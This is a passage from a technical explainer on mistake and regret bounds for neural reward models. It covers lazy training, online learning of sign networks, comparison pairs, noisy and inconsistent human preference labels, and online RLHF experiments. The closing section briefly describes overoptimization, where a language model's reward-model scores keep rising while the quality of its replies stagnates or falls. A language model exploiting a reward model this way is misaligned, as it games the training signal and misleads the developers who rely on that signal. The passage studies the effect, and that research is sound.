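This is the leaky network's original bound with α = 1/H. For |w*| = 10 and η = 1, the bound is 30,000 updates with ten neurons and 300 million with 1,000.

The result also isn't quite a mistake bound, because it doesn't count mistakes that don't lead to an update. These happen when all neurons are off for a draft and the noise switches none of them on, which is rare with many neurons and plenty of noise.

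Wang and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 20 neurons on 20 to 200 random examples with 128 features, running each combination 100 times. Their method reached essentially zero training loss in every run, while ordinary SGD often got stuck, especially in the smaller networks. The noisy version also always succeeded on a set of flower measurements and on 2,000 MNIST images of threes and fives.

### Why the proof fails for comparison pairs

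One could apply the leaky network's theorem to comparisons by feeding the network the difference between the two drafts' features. But the network would then no longer score each draft separately, and its preferences could be circular.

A reward model has to score the two drafts in a pair separately. Let a be the features of the preferred draft and b those of the rejected one. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − (N(a) − N(b))), and we assume w*·a − w*·b ≥ 1 for every pair.

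The limit on length still holds, with a larger constant. The cross term is now 2η(N(a) − N(b)), which is below 2η in any update. But progress is no longer certain. Apart from the factor ηv, a neuron with weights w adds

σ′(w·a)(w*·a) − σ′(w·b)(w*·b)

to W·W*, where σ′ is the slope of σ. The neuron may have a different slope for each draft. Suppose the true scores w*·a and w*·b are 10 and 9, and α = 0.1.

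| Slope for the preferred draft | Slope for the rejected draft | Neuron's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −8 |

In the last row, the neuron has a negative input for the preferred draft and a positive one for the rejected draft. The update adds a tenth of the preferred draft's features and subtracts all of the rejected draft's, which moves the neuron's weights away from their reference values. If every neuron is in this state, W·W* falls, and the proof does not limit the number of updates.

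This invalidates the proof but doesn't show that training fails. Other neurons may make more than enough progress to compensate, later updates may reverse the loss, and a different choice of reference weights might give a valid proof.

Unlike with a linear reward, adding a constant to both true scores can change the progress here, because different slopes may multiply the two scores. If the true scores were 1 and 0 instead of 10 and 9, the progress in the last row would be 0.1 instead of −8.

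Progress is assured if every preferred draft has a true score above zero and every rejected draft a score below zero. Both parts of the expression then help, and each neuron's progress is at least α times the true lead. If the features of each draft have length at most 1, the original argument gives

M ≤ (|w*|²/α²) · (4 + 2/η),

which is 60,000 for |w*| = 10, α = 0.1 and η = 1. But this condition means that no draft can win one comparison and lose another. The comparisons then only sort drafts into good and bad, as in the original problem with single labels.

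We can make a less restrictive argument by averaging over many neurons. If the starting weights are random and symmetric around zero, the average slope is (1 + α)/2 for either draft. A neuron's average progress at the start is therefore (1 + α)/2 times the true lead, or 0.55 in the example, however high the two scores are. In a wide network, the actual average is likely to be close to this. The proof could then work for pairs as long as few neurons change their slopes during training.

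### Very wide networks

This happens in very wide networks with a common way of scaling the weights. Each neuron contributes so little to the output that the network can fit the data while every neuron barely moves. Theorists call this lazy training. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026), the definition is that the parameters stay close to their starting values W₀ and the network is well approximated by its linearisation there:

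N(x; W) ≈ N(x; W₀) + g(x)·(W − W₀).

The vector g(x) lists how fast the output changes with each hidden weight at the start of training. Its entries are called tangent features, and the inner product of these vectors for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel. The features stay almost fixed, so the network behaves much like a linear model on a frozen network. But tangent features also reflect the effect of changing the hidden weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that this can make the kernel richer than one based on the hidden layer's outputs alone.

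Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, count the steps that a wide, plain ReLU network needs. They assume that the tangent features of an infinitely wide network separate the data with margin γ. The network trains its hidden layer on the logistic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For n examples, a step size η of at most 1 and a target loss ε, let

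λ = (4/γ) · (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)).

If the network has at least 4096λ²/γ⁶ neurons, the average training loss over the first 2λ²/(ηε) steps is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − 3δ over the random starting weights.

A similar result holds for SGD on examples that arrive one at a time, and its proof also bounds the number of mistakes. If p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, the sum of 1 − p over all rounds is at most 4λ/(γη). Each mistake has p of at most 1/2 and so adds at least 1/2 to the sum, which means there are at most 8λ/(γη) mistakes over those rounds. Apart from logarithms, this bound grows as 1/γ², like the perceptron's. It doesn't extend to an endless sequence, because a longer sequence requires a wider network and allows more mistakes.

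The proof must show that the neurons barely move. It first assumes that no neuron has moved beyond a small limit. Few neurons can then have switched on or off for any example, so the tangent features have hardly changed and still separate the data. An argument much like the perceptron's then bounds the total size of the updates. This total is too small to carry any neuron past the limit, which justifies the initial assumption.

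If the data are linearly separable with margin 0.1, the tangent features have a margin of at least 0.05, because each ReLU neuron is on half of the time. For a million rounds, η = 1 and 95% confidence, the proof allows about 100,000 mistakes and requires about 10¹⁷ neurons. At that width, no neuron's weights move by more than 0.00016. Even with a tangent margin of 0.25, the proof requires about 470 billion neurons. The word "polylogarithmic" in the paper's title describes how the width grows with the number of examples, but the width also grows as 1/γ⁸, where γ is the tangent margin.

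The theorem also covers rules that aren't linear. In one of the paper's examples, inputs have d features but the label depends only on the first two. The label is positive if the first is nonzero and the second is zero, and negative if the first is zero and the second is nonzero. Reversing the sign of every feature leaves the label unchanged, so no linear rule without an intercept can classify every input correctly. The tangent features still have a margin of at least 1/(60d). Any finite set of inputs has a positive margin if no two of them are parallel, but the margin may be tiny. With random labels, it is usually at most 1/√(20n).

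The same proof works for comparison pairs, with smaller steps and larger constants, if the differences between the two drafts' tangent features have a margin. The output is still the slopes times the inputs, so the proof can use the convexity of the loss as before. If the true reward is linear and is at least γ₀ higher for the better draft in every pair, the average slope of 1/2 gives a tangent margin of at least γ₀/2. The failure in the last row of the table is harmless here because other neurons outweigh it on average.

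The sequence of pairs must not depend on the random starting weights, because an adversary who can see the weights might pick drafts for which the neurons are far from average.

### Do trained networks stay near their starting weights?

Many theorists doubt that lazy training explains the success of neural networks. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the hidden layers learn no features in the infinitely wide limit, and concludes, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." The limit depends on how one scales the weights and the steps. According to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), the mean-field and μP scalings allow wide networks to learn features. The same paper partly defends lazy training by proposing a different definition of features, under which they change even in that regime.

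Fine-tuning is different because the model starts with useful features from pre-training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) studies language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Reinforcement learning consistently changed the models' internal features only slightly, and less than supervised fine-tuning did. The paper also compares the tangent kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on 256 samples. It concludes that reinforcement learning keeps the model in the lazy regime.

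It is unclear whether this holds for reward models. Developers usually train them on labelled comparisons, which is closer to supervised fine-tuning, where the features moved more. Even if a reward model stayed close to its starting point, a mistake bound would require its tangent features to separate a person's preferences with a margin, which a stable kernel doesn't guarantee.

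## Deep networks on an adversarial sequence

The guarantee for very wide networks fails if an adversary can see the starting weights, and it doesn't cover an endless sequence. In *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) prove mistake bounds without either restriction, for networks of any depth and width. The learner that achieves these bounds takes a weighted vote among an enormous number of simulated experts instead of training a network.

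### Networks of yes-or-no neurons

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It outputs +1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise. A network with this sign activation is a perceptron with extra layers.

In each round, an adversary picks an input with d features and length at most 1. The learner predicts a label from a finite list and then sees the correct one, which an unknown target network computes. Suppose first that the label records whether the shopkeeper accepts a draft.

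Practical networks rarely use the sign activation. Daniely and colleagues argue that their results extend to any activation that matches the sign activation whenever a neuron's weighted sum is at least some margin from zero. The ReLU doesn't qualify, because its output grows with the sum when the sum is positive.

### Why a margin at the output isn't enough

A simple network has one feature x, one hidden neuron that outputs the sign of x − θ, and an output neuron that copies the result. The output neuron receives only +1 or −1, so its margin is 1, the largest possible. But the network is the threshold on a line, so an adversary can force it to make an unlimited number of mistakes.

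Continuous activations have a similar problem if the learner must predict the output exactly. Geneson, Li and Tang (2025), in *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps*, show that a single neuron with an invertible activation is easy to learn, since each correction gives the learner a linear equation for the weights. With two or more layers, no learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks*, prove this for two hidden ReLU neurons with all weights between −1 and 1. Their network outputs 0 on one side of a threshold and a small number ε on the other. The adversary can force any number of mistakes by making ε small enough. Forcing twenty mistakes requires an ε of about 0.0000002, so each mistake is tiny. Doron-Arad and colleagues also prove that the total squared error can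 be kept finite on an endless sequence.

Daniely and colleagues therefore require a margin in the first hidden layer. Each neuron in that layer has a flat boundary where its weighted sum is zero, and every input must be at least γ from every boundary. The adversary then can't choose inputs ever closer to a boundary, as it did with θ. The later layers don't need a margin, because they only turn a list of +1s and −1s into a label.

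### Counting regions

The first-layer boundaries divide the input space into regions. All inputs in a region produce the same first-layer outputs and so get the same label. To predict correctly, the learner must determine where the regions are and which label each one has.

The number of regions that contain inputs depends on the totally separable packing number TS(d, γ). This is the largest number of balls of radius γ that can be placed in d dimensions, with their centres in the ball of radius 1, so that any two can be separated by a hyperplane that doesn't cut through any ball. In two dimensions, for example, straight lines can separate discs in a square grid this way, but not discs in a tight staggered packing, because the rows interlock.

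We can place a ball of radius γ around one input from each occupied region. Any two of these regions lie on opposite sides of some first-layer boundary, and that boundary is at least γ from every input. It therefore separates the two balls without cutting any other ball, so there are at most TS(d, γ) occupied regions.

For γ ≤ 1/2, Daniely and colleagues prove

max{(2⌊1/(2γ√d)⌋)^d, d} ≤ TS(d, γ) ≤ (1.5/γ)^d.

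The upper bound comes from comparing volumes. The balls don't overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, so there are at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of them. This is at most (1.5/γ)^d exactly when γ ≤ 1/2.

The paper's abstract instead states the lower bound for γ ≥ 1/2, as does the version that Daniely and colleagues published at NeurIPS. The inequality sign must be backwards, because at γ = 1 only two balls fit in any number of dimensions, so TS(d, 1) can't be at least d.

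### A million forced mistakes

For some networks, an adversary can force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to TS(d, γ) + 1/γ². The second term comes from the perceptron's lower bound and holds only when there are at least 1/γ² features.

With ten features and γ = 0.1, the abstract's rounded formula, 1/(γ√d)^d, gives 100,000 mistakes. The theorem guarantees only 1,024 because it rounds down inside the brackets. A direct construction in which each feature takes one of the values −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 does better than both. It gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs, all of length below 1. Boundaries at −0.2, 0 and 0.2 for each feature separate all the inputs and are at least 0.1 from each one.

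The adversary sends each input once and declares every prediction wrong. Some target network must agree with all these answers, and Daniely and colleagues show how to build one. Its first layer has 30 neurons, one for each boundary. The second layer has one neuron for each input labelled +1, which outputs +1 for that input only, and the output neuron computes whether any of them did. A deterministic learner makes 1,048,576 mistakes, because the labels it has seen contain no information about the next one. On linearly separable data with the same margin, the perceptron would make at most 100.

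### Experts that guess the hidden corrections

Daniely and colleagues also give a learner that makes at most about TS(d, γ)/γ² mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner needs to imitate only a few neurons in the target network's first layer, even if that layer has millions.

We remove neurons until removing any other would merge two regions with different labels. Each of the g remaining neurons then has a pair of occupied regions that have different labels and differ only in that neuron's output. We draw a line between the two regions in each pair. The lines can't form a loop, because a walk around a loop would flip each neuron's output an even number of times, and each neuron has only one line. Without loops, g lines connect at least g + 1 regions, so g is less than TS(d, γ).

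By Novikoff's theorem, a perceptron could learn each of these g neurons with at most 1/γ² mistakes if it were given the neuron's correct outputs. But the learner receives only the final label, so it simulates a large collection of experts. Each expert runs g perceptrons and has a fixed list of rounds in which to update each one. Together, the experts cover every possible set of lists.

One expert has exactly the right lists. Its perceptrons misidentify the region in at most g/γ² rounds. In the other rounds, the expert errs at most once per occupied region, because it stores that region's label after the first error. In total, it makes at most 2·TS(d, γ)/γ² mistakes.

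The learner predicts the label with the most weight behind it. After a mistake, it halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. If there are n experts and the best one makes m mistakes, the learner makes T ≤ 3(m + log₂ n) mistakes. Although n is enormous, log₂ n is only about (g/γ²)·log₂ T. It depends on T rather than the total number of rounds because rounds without a mistake change nothing, so the lists can leave them out. Substituting this value for log₂ n and solving the inequality for T gives the bound.

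The learner has to consult more than g^g experts in every round. Daniely and colleagues take g to be at least 1/γ even under the more favourable assumptions described below, so γ = 0.1 requires more than ten billion experts. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve similar bounds.

### Two hidden directions

The bound is much lower if the label depends on only a few combinations of the features. Suppose the shopkeeper judges drafts by their warmth and clarity, each a weighted sum of thousands of features, with weights the learner doesn't know. This is a multi-index model, and the weighted sums are its directions. For k directions, Daniely and colleagues replace TS(d, γ) with TS(k, γ). With two directions and γ = 0.1, the bound is 15² · 100 = 22,500 mistakes, however many features there are. (The abstract's rougher formula, (1.5/γ)^(k+2), gives 50,625.) Including the constants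 and logarithms from the proof raises the bound to about 1.5 million.

Suppose a first-layer neuron also responds to something other than warmth and clarity, and the label changes at its boundary. We could then cross the boundary without changing either quality, and the label would change even though it depends only on those two. Such a neuron therefore can't affect the label, and the learner needs to imitate only neurons that respond to warmth and clarity alone. (The published proof applies this argument to a smallest set of neurons that fits the inputs, which may by chance include an irrelevant neuron. Discarding the irrelevant ones first fixes this.)

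### A margin at every neuron

The other way to remove the dependence on the number of features is to require a margin γ at every neuron in every layer. Each neuron's incoming weight vector has length 1, and each hidden layer's output is scaled to length 1. For L hidden layers and Y possible labels, the bound is then about log(Y)/γ^(4L+2).

In a network with one hidden layer, the output neuron computes a weighted vote of the hidden neurons, and the margin ensures that the vote is never close. A random sample of hidden neurons, drawn in proportion to their weights, will therefore usually give the same majority. About 1/γ² neurons are enough for one input, and about 1/γ⁴, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for all inputs at once. In a deeper network, we can replace each sampled neuron's inputs with a sample from the layer before, and so on back to the first layer. The learner then has to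 imitate about 1/γ^(4L) first-layer neurons and may make up to 1/γ² mistakes on each.

The table gives the upper bounds for γ = 0.1 and two labels, without logarithms and constants.

| Assumption | Formula | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer margin, 10 features | (1.5/γ)¹⁰/γ² | 58 trillion |
| First-layer margin, 2 hidden directions | (1.5/γ)²/γ² | 22,500 |
| Margin at every neuron, 1 hidden layer | 1/γ⁶ | 1 million |
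| Margin at every neuron, 2 hidden layers | 1/γ¹⁰ | 10 billion |
| Margin at every neuron, 3 hidden layers | 1/γ¹⁴ | 100 trillion |

The stronger assumption doesn't improve the bound with ten features and three hidden layers. It lowers the bound greatly when there are thousands of features, but only to 100 trillion mistakes, which is still far too many for practical use.

Nobody knows whether the bound has to grow exponentially with depth. Daniely and colleagues' lower bound for this case is proportional to the smaller of 1/γ² and d, so it is at most on the order of 100 here. The network that forced a million mistakes isn't an example of this case, because its second-layer neurons have a margin of only 1/60.

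Doron-Arad and colleagues bound the worst-case total squared error for ReLU networks with k neurons in each hidden layer and L layers, counting the output layer. If the number of features is much larger than k^L, this total must grow at least in proportion to k^L, and they prove an upper bound that matches up to logarithms. But small errors contribute little to the total, and these networks have no margins, so the result doesn't settle the worst-case number of mistakes.

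### When the margin is unknown

The learner needs to know the margin and the exponent in its mistake bound in advance. Daniely and colleagues remove this requirement by trying many combinations of the two values and abandoning each one after too many mistakes. If M is the bound when both values are known, they state a bound proportional to M⁴ when they are unknown. For M = 22,500, M⁴ is about 3 × 10¹⁷. The method can also run the learners for both special cases side by side, without knowing which assumption gives the better bound.

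They ask whether a better search exists. For the learner based on packing, we can reduce the search overhead to logarithmic factors by guessing the number of regions and the value of 1/γ² separately, each as a power of two. For each product of the two guesses, we try only about log₂ M combinations before doubling the product.

### When some labels are wrong

Suppose the adversary may replace some of the correct labels. Daniely and colleagues define regret in this setting as the expected number of rounds in which the learner's prediction differs from the label it is shown, minus the number of labels the adversary changed. They prove a regret bound of Õ(√(MT)) over T ≥ 2M rounds, where M is the mistake bound with correct labels. The learner has to randomise its predictions.

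The proof uses a method from *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, 2023). For every set of at most M rounds, one expert runs the original learner and shows it only the labels from those rounds. One of these sets contains exactly the rounds in which the label is correct and its expert's prediction is wrong, so that expert makes at most M mistakes in rounds with correct labels. A randomised weighted vote of the experts does almost as well as the best expert.

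For M = 22,500, √(MT) is 150,000 after a million rounds, or 15% of rounds. After 100 million rounds, the share falls to 1.5%. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the long-run error rate against the correct labels is at most about 2%, because each wrong label can count twice.

*Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) removes the logarithmic factor from the general version of this bound for classes with finite Littlestone dimension. The class of sign networks has infinite Littlestone dimension, as the threshold example shows, and the margin depends on the inputs as well as the network, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

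### Earlier bounds for smoother networks

*Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) had already bounded regret for networks whose activations have a limited slope, but its proof doesn't provide an algorithm. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) gives the underlying complexity bound explicitly. The bound includes a factor for the weight limit in each layer and a factor for the slope limit in each hidden layer, and the resulting regret grows as √(T·log d).

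A margin at every neuron lets us replace the sign activation with a ramp of slope 1/γ without changing any output. Daniely and colleagues point out that the older regret bound depends on the number of features and on the sum of the absolute weights into each neuron, which could grow with the network's width. Under their scaling, this sum is at most √d in the first layer and 1 in later layers, so the older bound grows as √(T·d·log d)·(2/γ)^(L+1), compared with √T/γ^(2L+1) for the new one. With three hidden layers, that is 1/γ⁴ instead of 1/γ⁷, so the older bound has the better dependence on the margin. But it keeps growing with T even if every label is correct, whereas the new learner then makes only a finite number of mistakes.

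An efficient learner would be possible if a person could give exact scores instead of labels. Doron-Arad and colleagues assume that the score changes by at most S when no feature changes by more than 1. Their learner uses past scores to compute the highest and lowest values a new score could have, and predicts the midpoint. With d features, the prediction is off by more than ε in at most (8S/ε)^d rounds. For S = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 6,400 rounds with two features but about 10¹⁹ with ten.

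### Comparison pairs

We can apply these results to a comparison pair by joining the two drafts' features into one input and using the shopkeeper's preferred draft as the label. The target network contains two copies of her reward network, one for each draft, and an output neuron that compares their scores. This doubles the number of features and hidden directions. Scaling the joined input back to length 1 also divides the margin by √2. For a reward with two hidden directions and γ = 0.1, the bound rises from 22,500 to 40.5 million.

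Most of this increase is avoidable. The 40.5 million also allows for networks with cyclic preferences, which a reward network can't have because it gives each region a single score. Each expert can instead identify the region of each draft separately and guess a ranking of the regions. There are at most 225 regions, so guessing their order adds only about 1,440 to log₂ n. Each expert may also make up to 225 extra mistakes on regions it hasn't seen. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound is still roughly 22,500.

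### Why this doesn't carry over to gradient descent

The upper bounds apply to a learner that can consult every expert in the collection. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights in small steps, and the proof does not limit how many mistakes it makes. It also can't train a sign network directly, because the activation's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The lower bound does apply to gradient descent from fixed starting weights, because it is a deterministic learner, so the adversary with ten features can force it to make a million mistakes.

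Doron-Arad and colleagues also prove a general limit on efficient training. It covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of hidden neurons, two or more, and learners that always predict with a network of the same form. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, no such learner can run in polynomial time and keep its total squared error far below the number of features, d. Without a time limit, a total error that grows only as a power of log d is possible. The result applies to gradient descent on a network of the same size, but leaves open whether training a larger network would avoid the problem.

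## Deep reward models trained on human comparisons

To build a reward model, developers replace a language model's final layer with one that outputs a score, then train the whole network by gradient descent on people's comparisons. They don't run a vote over billions of simulated experts. The mistake and regret bounds apply to such a reward model only if its labels and training meet the bounds' assumptions. Recent data are relevant to four of these assumptions: labels don't contradict each other, the best reply leads by a clear gap, features stay fixed, and replies keep coming from the same distribution.

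### The same question three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply as before in 68% of them. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) when their first preference had been slight and 74% (34 of 46) otherwise.

A person who picks the better reply with probability p, independently each time, agrees with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 68% when p is 80%. If some comparisons are harder than others, the average p is lower, so even the true reward function would contradict at least a fifth of the answers. A perceptron fed such labels would update in at least a fifth of all rounds, however long it had been learning. (With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.)

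Larger data sets also show a lot of disagreement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled human-verified comparisons without AI tools matched the original label 81% of the time on uncontroversial preferences and 76% on potentially controversial ones. Language models guided by human labels and similar examples matched it 93% and 84% of the time, so some of the human disagreement may come from missed details rather than unstable taste.

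When different people judge the same pair, agreement is about as low. *TaP* (2025) found close to 80% agreement on 300 random samples. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave its annotators written criteria to judge by and still removed 15% of its samples because the annotators reached no consensus. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found conflicting preferences in 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, a data set with three to five annotators per pair. This figure leaves out pairs on which every annotator was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

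Ordinary preference data are therefore not separable, so the finite bounds for the perceptron, the halving algorithm and Daniely and colleagues' learner do not apply. The hinge-loss bounds still hold, but they grow with the number of contradictions. Bounds that assume Bradley–Terry noise allow for contradictions, but only if the noise has that form.

### Noise that doesn't average out

Labels pooled from several people can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if each person follows it exactly. Suppose one shopkeeper gives drafts A, B and C rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and a second gives them 3, 3 and 0. If each labels half of the comparisons, A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single set of scores that fits both rates predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 95%. The pooled preferences are therefore not realizable for any reward model that gives each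 draft one score, however much data it is trained on.

Individual answers can also depend on things that have little to do with the reply. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one annotator had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found this in 136 of 683 pairs in the PRISM data set and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. One annotator gave the same friendly answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

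In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, and their errors leaned in one direction. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These are ratings rather than comparisons, and someone whose rating scale changes from day to day may still rank two replies consistently. But if noise shifts the average answer, a learner that averages more answers becomes more certain of the wrong reward.

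Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that noise models can give each annotator a separate noise parameter, but argue that no noise model can recover a preference the annotator never had. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

### Near-ties

In the memory study, 29 of the 75 repeated comparisons began with only a slight preference. Near-ties also occur when replies word the same answer differently, which can leave the best reply without a clear reward gap. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a model had to name the sentiment of a comment, and two of its sixteen replies were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

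In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) measured near-ties between whole models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had a win rate between 40% and 60%. The share was 14.2% in a data set of generated images and 41% on a platform for generated code. In the closest tenth of the Chatbot Arena pairs, the stronger model won at most 58.2% of the time. At that win rate, a test needs about 395 votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

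These figures measure the reward gap only indirectly, because two models can split their votes evenly when each clearly wins on half of the prompts. Lee also leaves out votes for a tie, and pairs of models with a clear difference tend to get more votes, so well-sampled pairs probably understate how common near-ties are.

APPO's guarantee can still hold when drafts are nearly tied if we tolerate small shortfalls. Its proof shows that in a round without a query, the top draft falls short of the best one by at most 2βΓ. If we count only shortfalls above 0.1 as mistakes, the threshold we would use for a reward gap of 0.1 gives the same limit on mistakes even when there is no gap. Regret can still grow without limit, because many small shortfalls add up. The greedy-refitting theorem can't be repaired this easily, because it uses the gap to show that the candidates have only finitely many different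 top choices.

### A guarantee that allows some close calls

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, replace the gap with a condition that allows close calls if they are rare enough. For any other reply y and any t between 0 and 1/2, they assume that

share of prompts on which P(best reply beats y) ≤ 1/2 + t is at most c · t^(α/(1−α)).

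The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α means clearer preferences. With c = 1 and α = 1/2, the best reply wins less than 60% of its comparisons with y on at most 10% of prompts, and less than 51% on at most 1% of prompts.

They fit a deep ReLU network to N comparisons by maximum likelihood and, like Kang, count only the regret of the top-ranked reply, averaged over prompts. Apart from logarithms and constants, they prove with high probability that

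regret ≤ N^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α))).

Here d is the number of input features and β measures how smooth the true reward is (roughly, how many of its derivatives stay bounded). The network's depth must grow approximately as √N.

The proof first bounds the squared error of the fitted reward, which falls as N^(−β/(d+2β)). It then shows that regret is at most proportional to this squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). Without the condition on close calls, the power is 1/3.

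A short argument improves the second step. The network scored its chosen reply at least as high as the best one, so the reward lost on a prompt is at most the sum of the network's errors on those two replies. Average regret is therefore at most √2 times the square root of the squared error, which gives a power of 1/2 without any condition. Under the condition, prompts with small reward gaps are rare, and on the others a wrong choice requires a large error. Bounding the two groups separately, with the best threshold between them, gives a power of 1/(2 − α), which improves on the published one for every α below 1.

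The table shows how many times more comparisons it takes to halve the guaranteed regret, for d = 10, β = 2 and c = 1, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| α | Most prompts on which the best reply may win less than 60% of the time | Published rate | Improved argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | All | 2.1 million times | 16,384 times |
| 1/2 | 10% | 16,384 times | 1,448 times |
| 2/3 | 1% | 3,251 times | 645 times |
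| 3/4 | 0.1% | 1,448 times | 431 times |
| Close to 1 | Almost none | 128 times | 128 times |

Clear preferences greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, but the number of features matters more. With 4,096 activations as input and the same smoothness, halving the guaranteed regret takes more than 10⁶⁰⁰ times as many comparisons, even when α is close to 1.

This guarantee bounds the error in terms of the number of comparisons in a data set collected in advance. It assumes that the best-fitting network is already known, and Luo and colleagues explicitly set training aside. The guarantee therefore gives no bound on how many updates or corrections the network needs.

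It also assumes a fixed list of possible replies and enough comparisons to connect all of them. A program that chooses among ten standard replies could meet both conditions, but one that writes new text for every email couldn't.

The paper's experiments use artificial data with ten features and two possible replies. With 16,384 training comparisons, regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, although many sizes did almost equally well. In a second experiment, the researchers made 10% to 80% of the comparisons nearly random, with preference probabilities between 40% and 60%. Regret was higher and varied more between runs as the share of these comparisons increased.

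### Features that move during training

The perceptron's proof, APPO's record of past queries and the ellipsoids of candidate weights all rely on fixed features. The features in Asghari and colleagues' reward model change during training. The model combines a language model with 9 billion parameters and a small network that turns the last layer's activations into a score, and training updates both parts on every batch of labels.

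A correction to one pair can then change the features of all the others. Suppose the score is a single activation, and two correctly ordered drafts have activations of 0.50 and 0.45. If training on an unrelated email moves these to 0.47 and 0.49, the program makes a mistake on a pair it used to get right. An uncertainty estimate based on the old activations would not predict this mistake.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows the features to change by analysing the network's parameters directly. It assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true reward, and that the score changes smoothly with the parameters. If the data set is large enough and the range of permitted parameters is small enough, the estimate's distance from the true setting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. Earlier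 work on nonlinear rewards had an error that remained even with unlimited data.

The theorem also requires the comparisons to be informative about every parameter. Each pair has a gradient, which records how fast the difference in score changes with each parameter at the true setting. Together, these gradients must span every direction in parameter space. A data set with fewer comparisons than parameters can't meet this requirement, so a model with 9 billion trained parameters would need at least 9 billion comparisons. Even that may not be enough, because networks often have redundant parameters. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every score unchanged, so no comparison can detect the difference.

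The leaky-ReLU bound does allow the hidden layer to learn, but its proof covers labels for single drafts and breaks down for comparison pairs.

### An update after every 64 choices

Asghari and colleagues train a reward model online at this scale. Their algorithm works through 200,000 prompts in batches of 64 and requests one choice per prompt. After each batch, it takes one gradient step that raises the probability the reward model gives to the observed choices. It then updates the language model to favour replies that the updated reward model scores highly.

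Training updates the reward model after every batch, even if the model predicted all 64 choices correctly. The number of updates therefore keeps growing as labels arrive, from about 312 after 20,000 labels to 3,125 after 200,000.

The larger reward model that simulated the person is based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and was trained on real human feedback. Its preferences are probably too complex for the learner to match exactly, which makes the test more realistic than one in which the learner's class contains the true reward. However, the same rater also judged the results. A model's win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the rater prefers its reply to the starting model's.

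They compared four ways of using the labels:

- Offline training collects all labels on the starting model's replies, then trains the reward model and finally the language model.
- Periodic training starts both models afresh after every 400 batches (25,600 labels), using all labels so far.
- Online training updates both models after every batch and picks the two replies at random.
- The full method also uses the ensemble of 100 small networks to choose the pair.

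The tenfold saving in labels comes from comparing the full method with offline training. An online version that trained the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model, did only somewhat better than offline training. The fitted curve behind the projected thousandfold saving keeps rising towards a 100% win rate, so the projection assumes that the win rate does not level off below that.

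### Collapse after a good start

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a number of batches and then get much worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A developer can go back to a version from before the collapse or lower the learning rate to delay the collapse, but both gave worse results than Asghari and colleagues' own method in their tests.

Asghari and colleagues stopped the win rate from collapsing with a small change to the language model's update, which they call an affirmative nudge. The original rule adjusts the probability of a reply in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that this reply beats the other one. If p is 0.7 for one reply, its signal is +0.2 and the other reply's is −0.2. The new rule adds a small positive number to both signals. Adding 0.05, for example, makes them +0.25 and −0.15. The better reply still gains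 on the worse one, but training pushes replies up more strongly than it pushes them down.

The collapse shows that a curve can still fall after rising for many batches. Because the nudge leaves the reward model's own update rule unchanged, we can't conclude from the collapse that the reward model had forgotten its corrections, or from the collapse's disappearance that the model had stopped making mistakes.

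### When the policy leaves the training data behind

In offline training, all the labels are for replies from the starting model. As the language model learns, its replies become less like those in the training data, and the reward model becomes less accurate on them. The reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the replies stagnates or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

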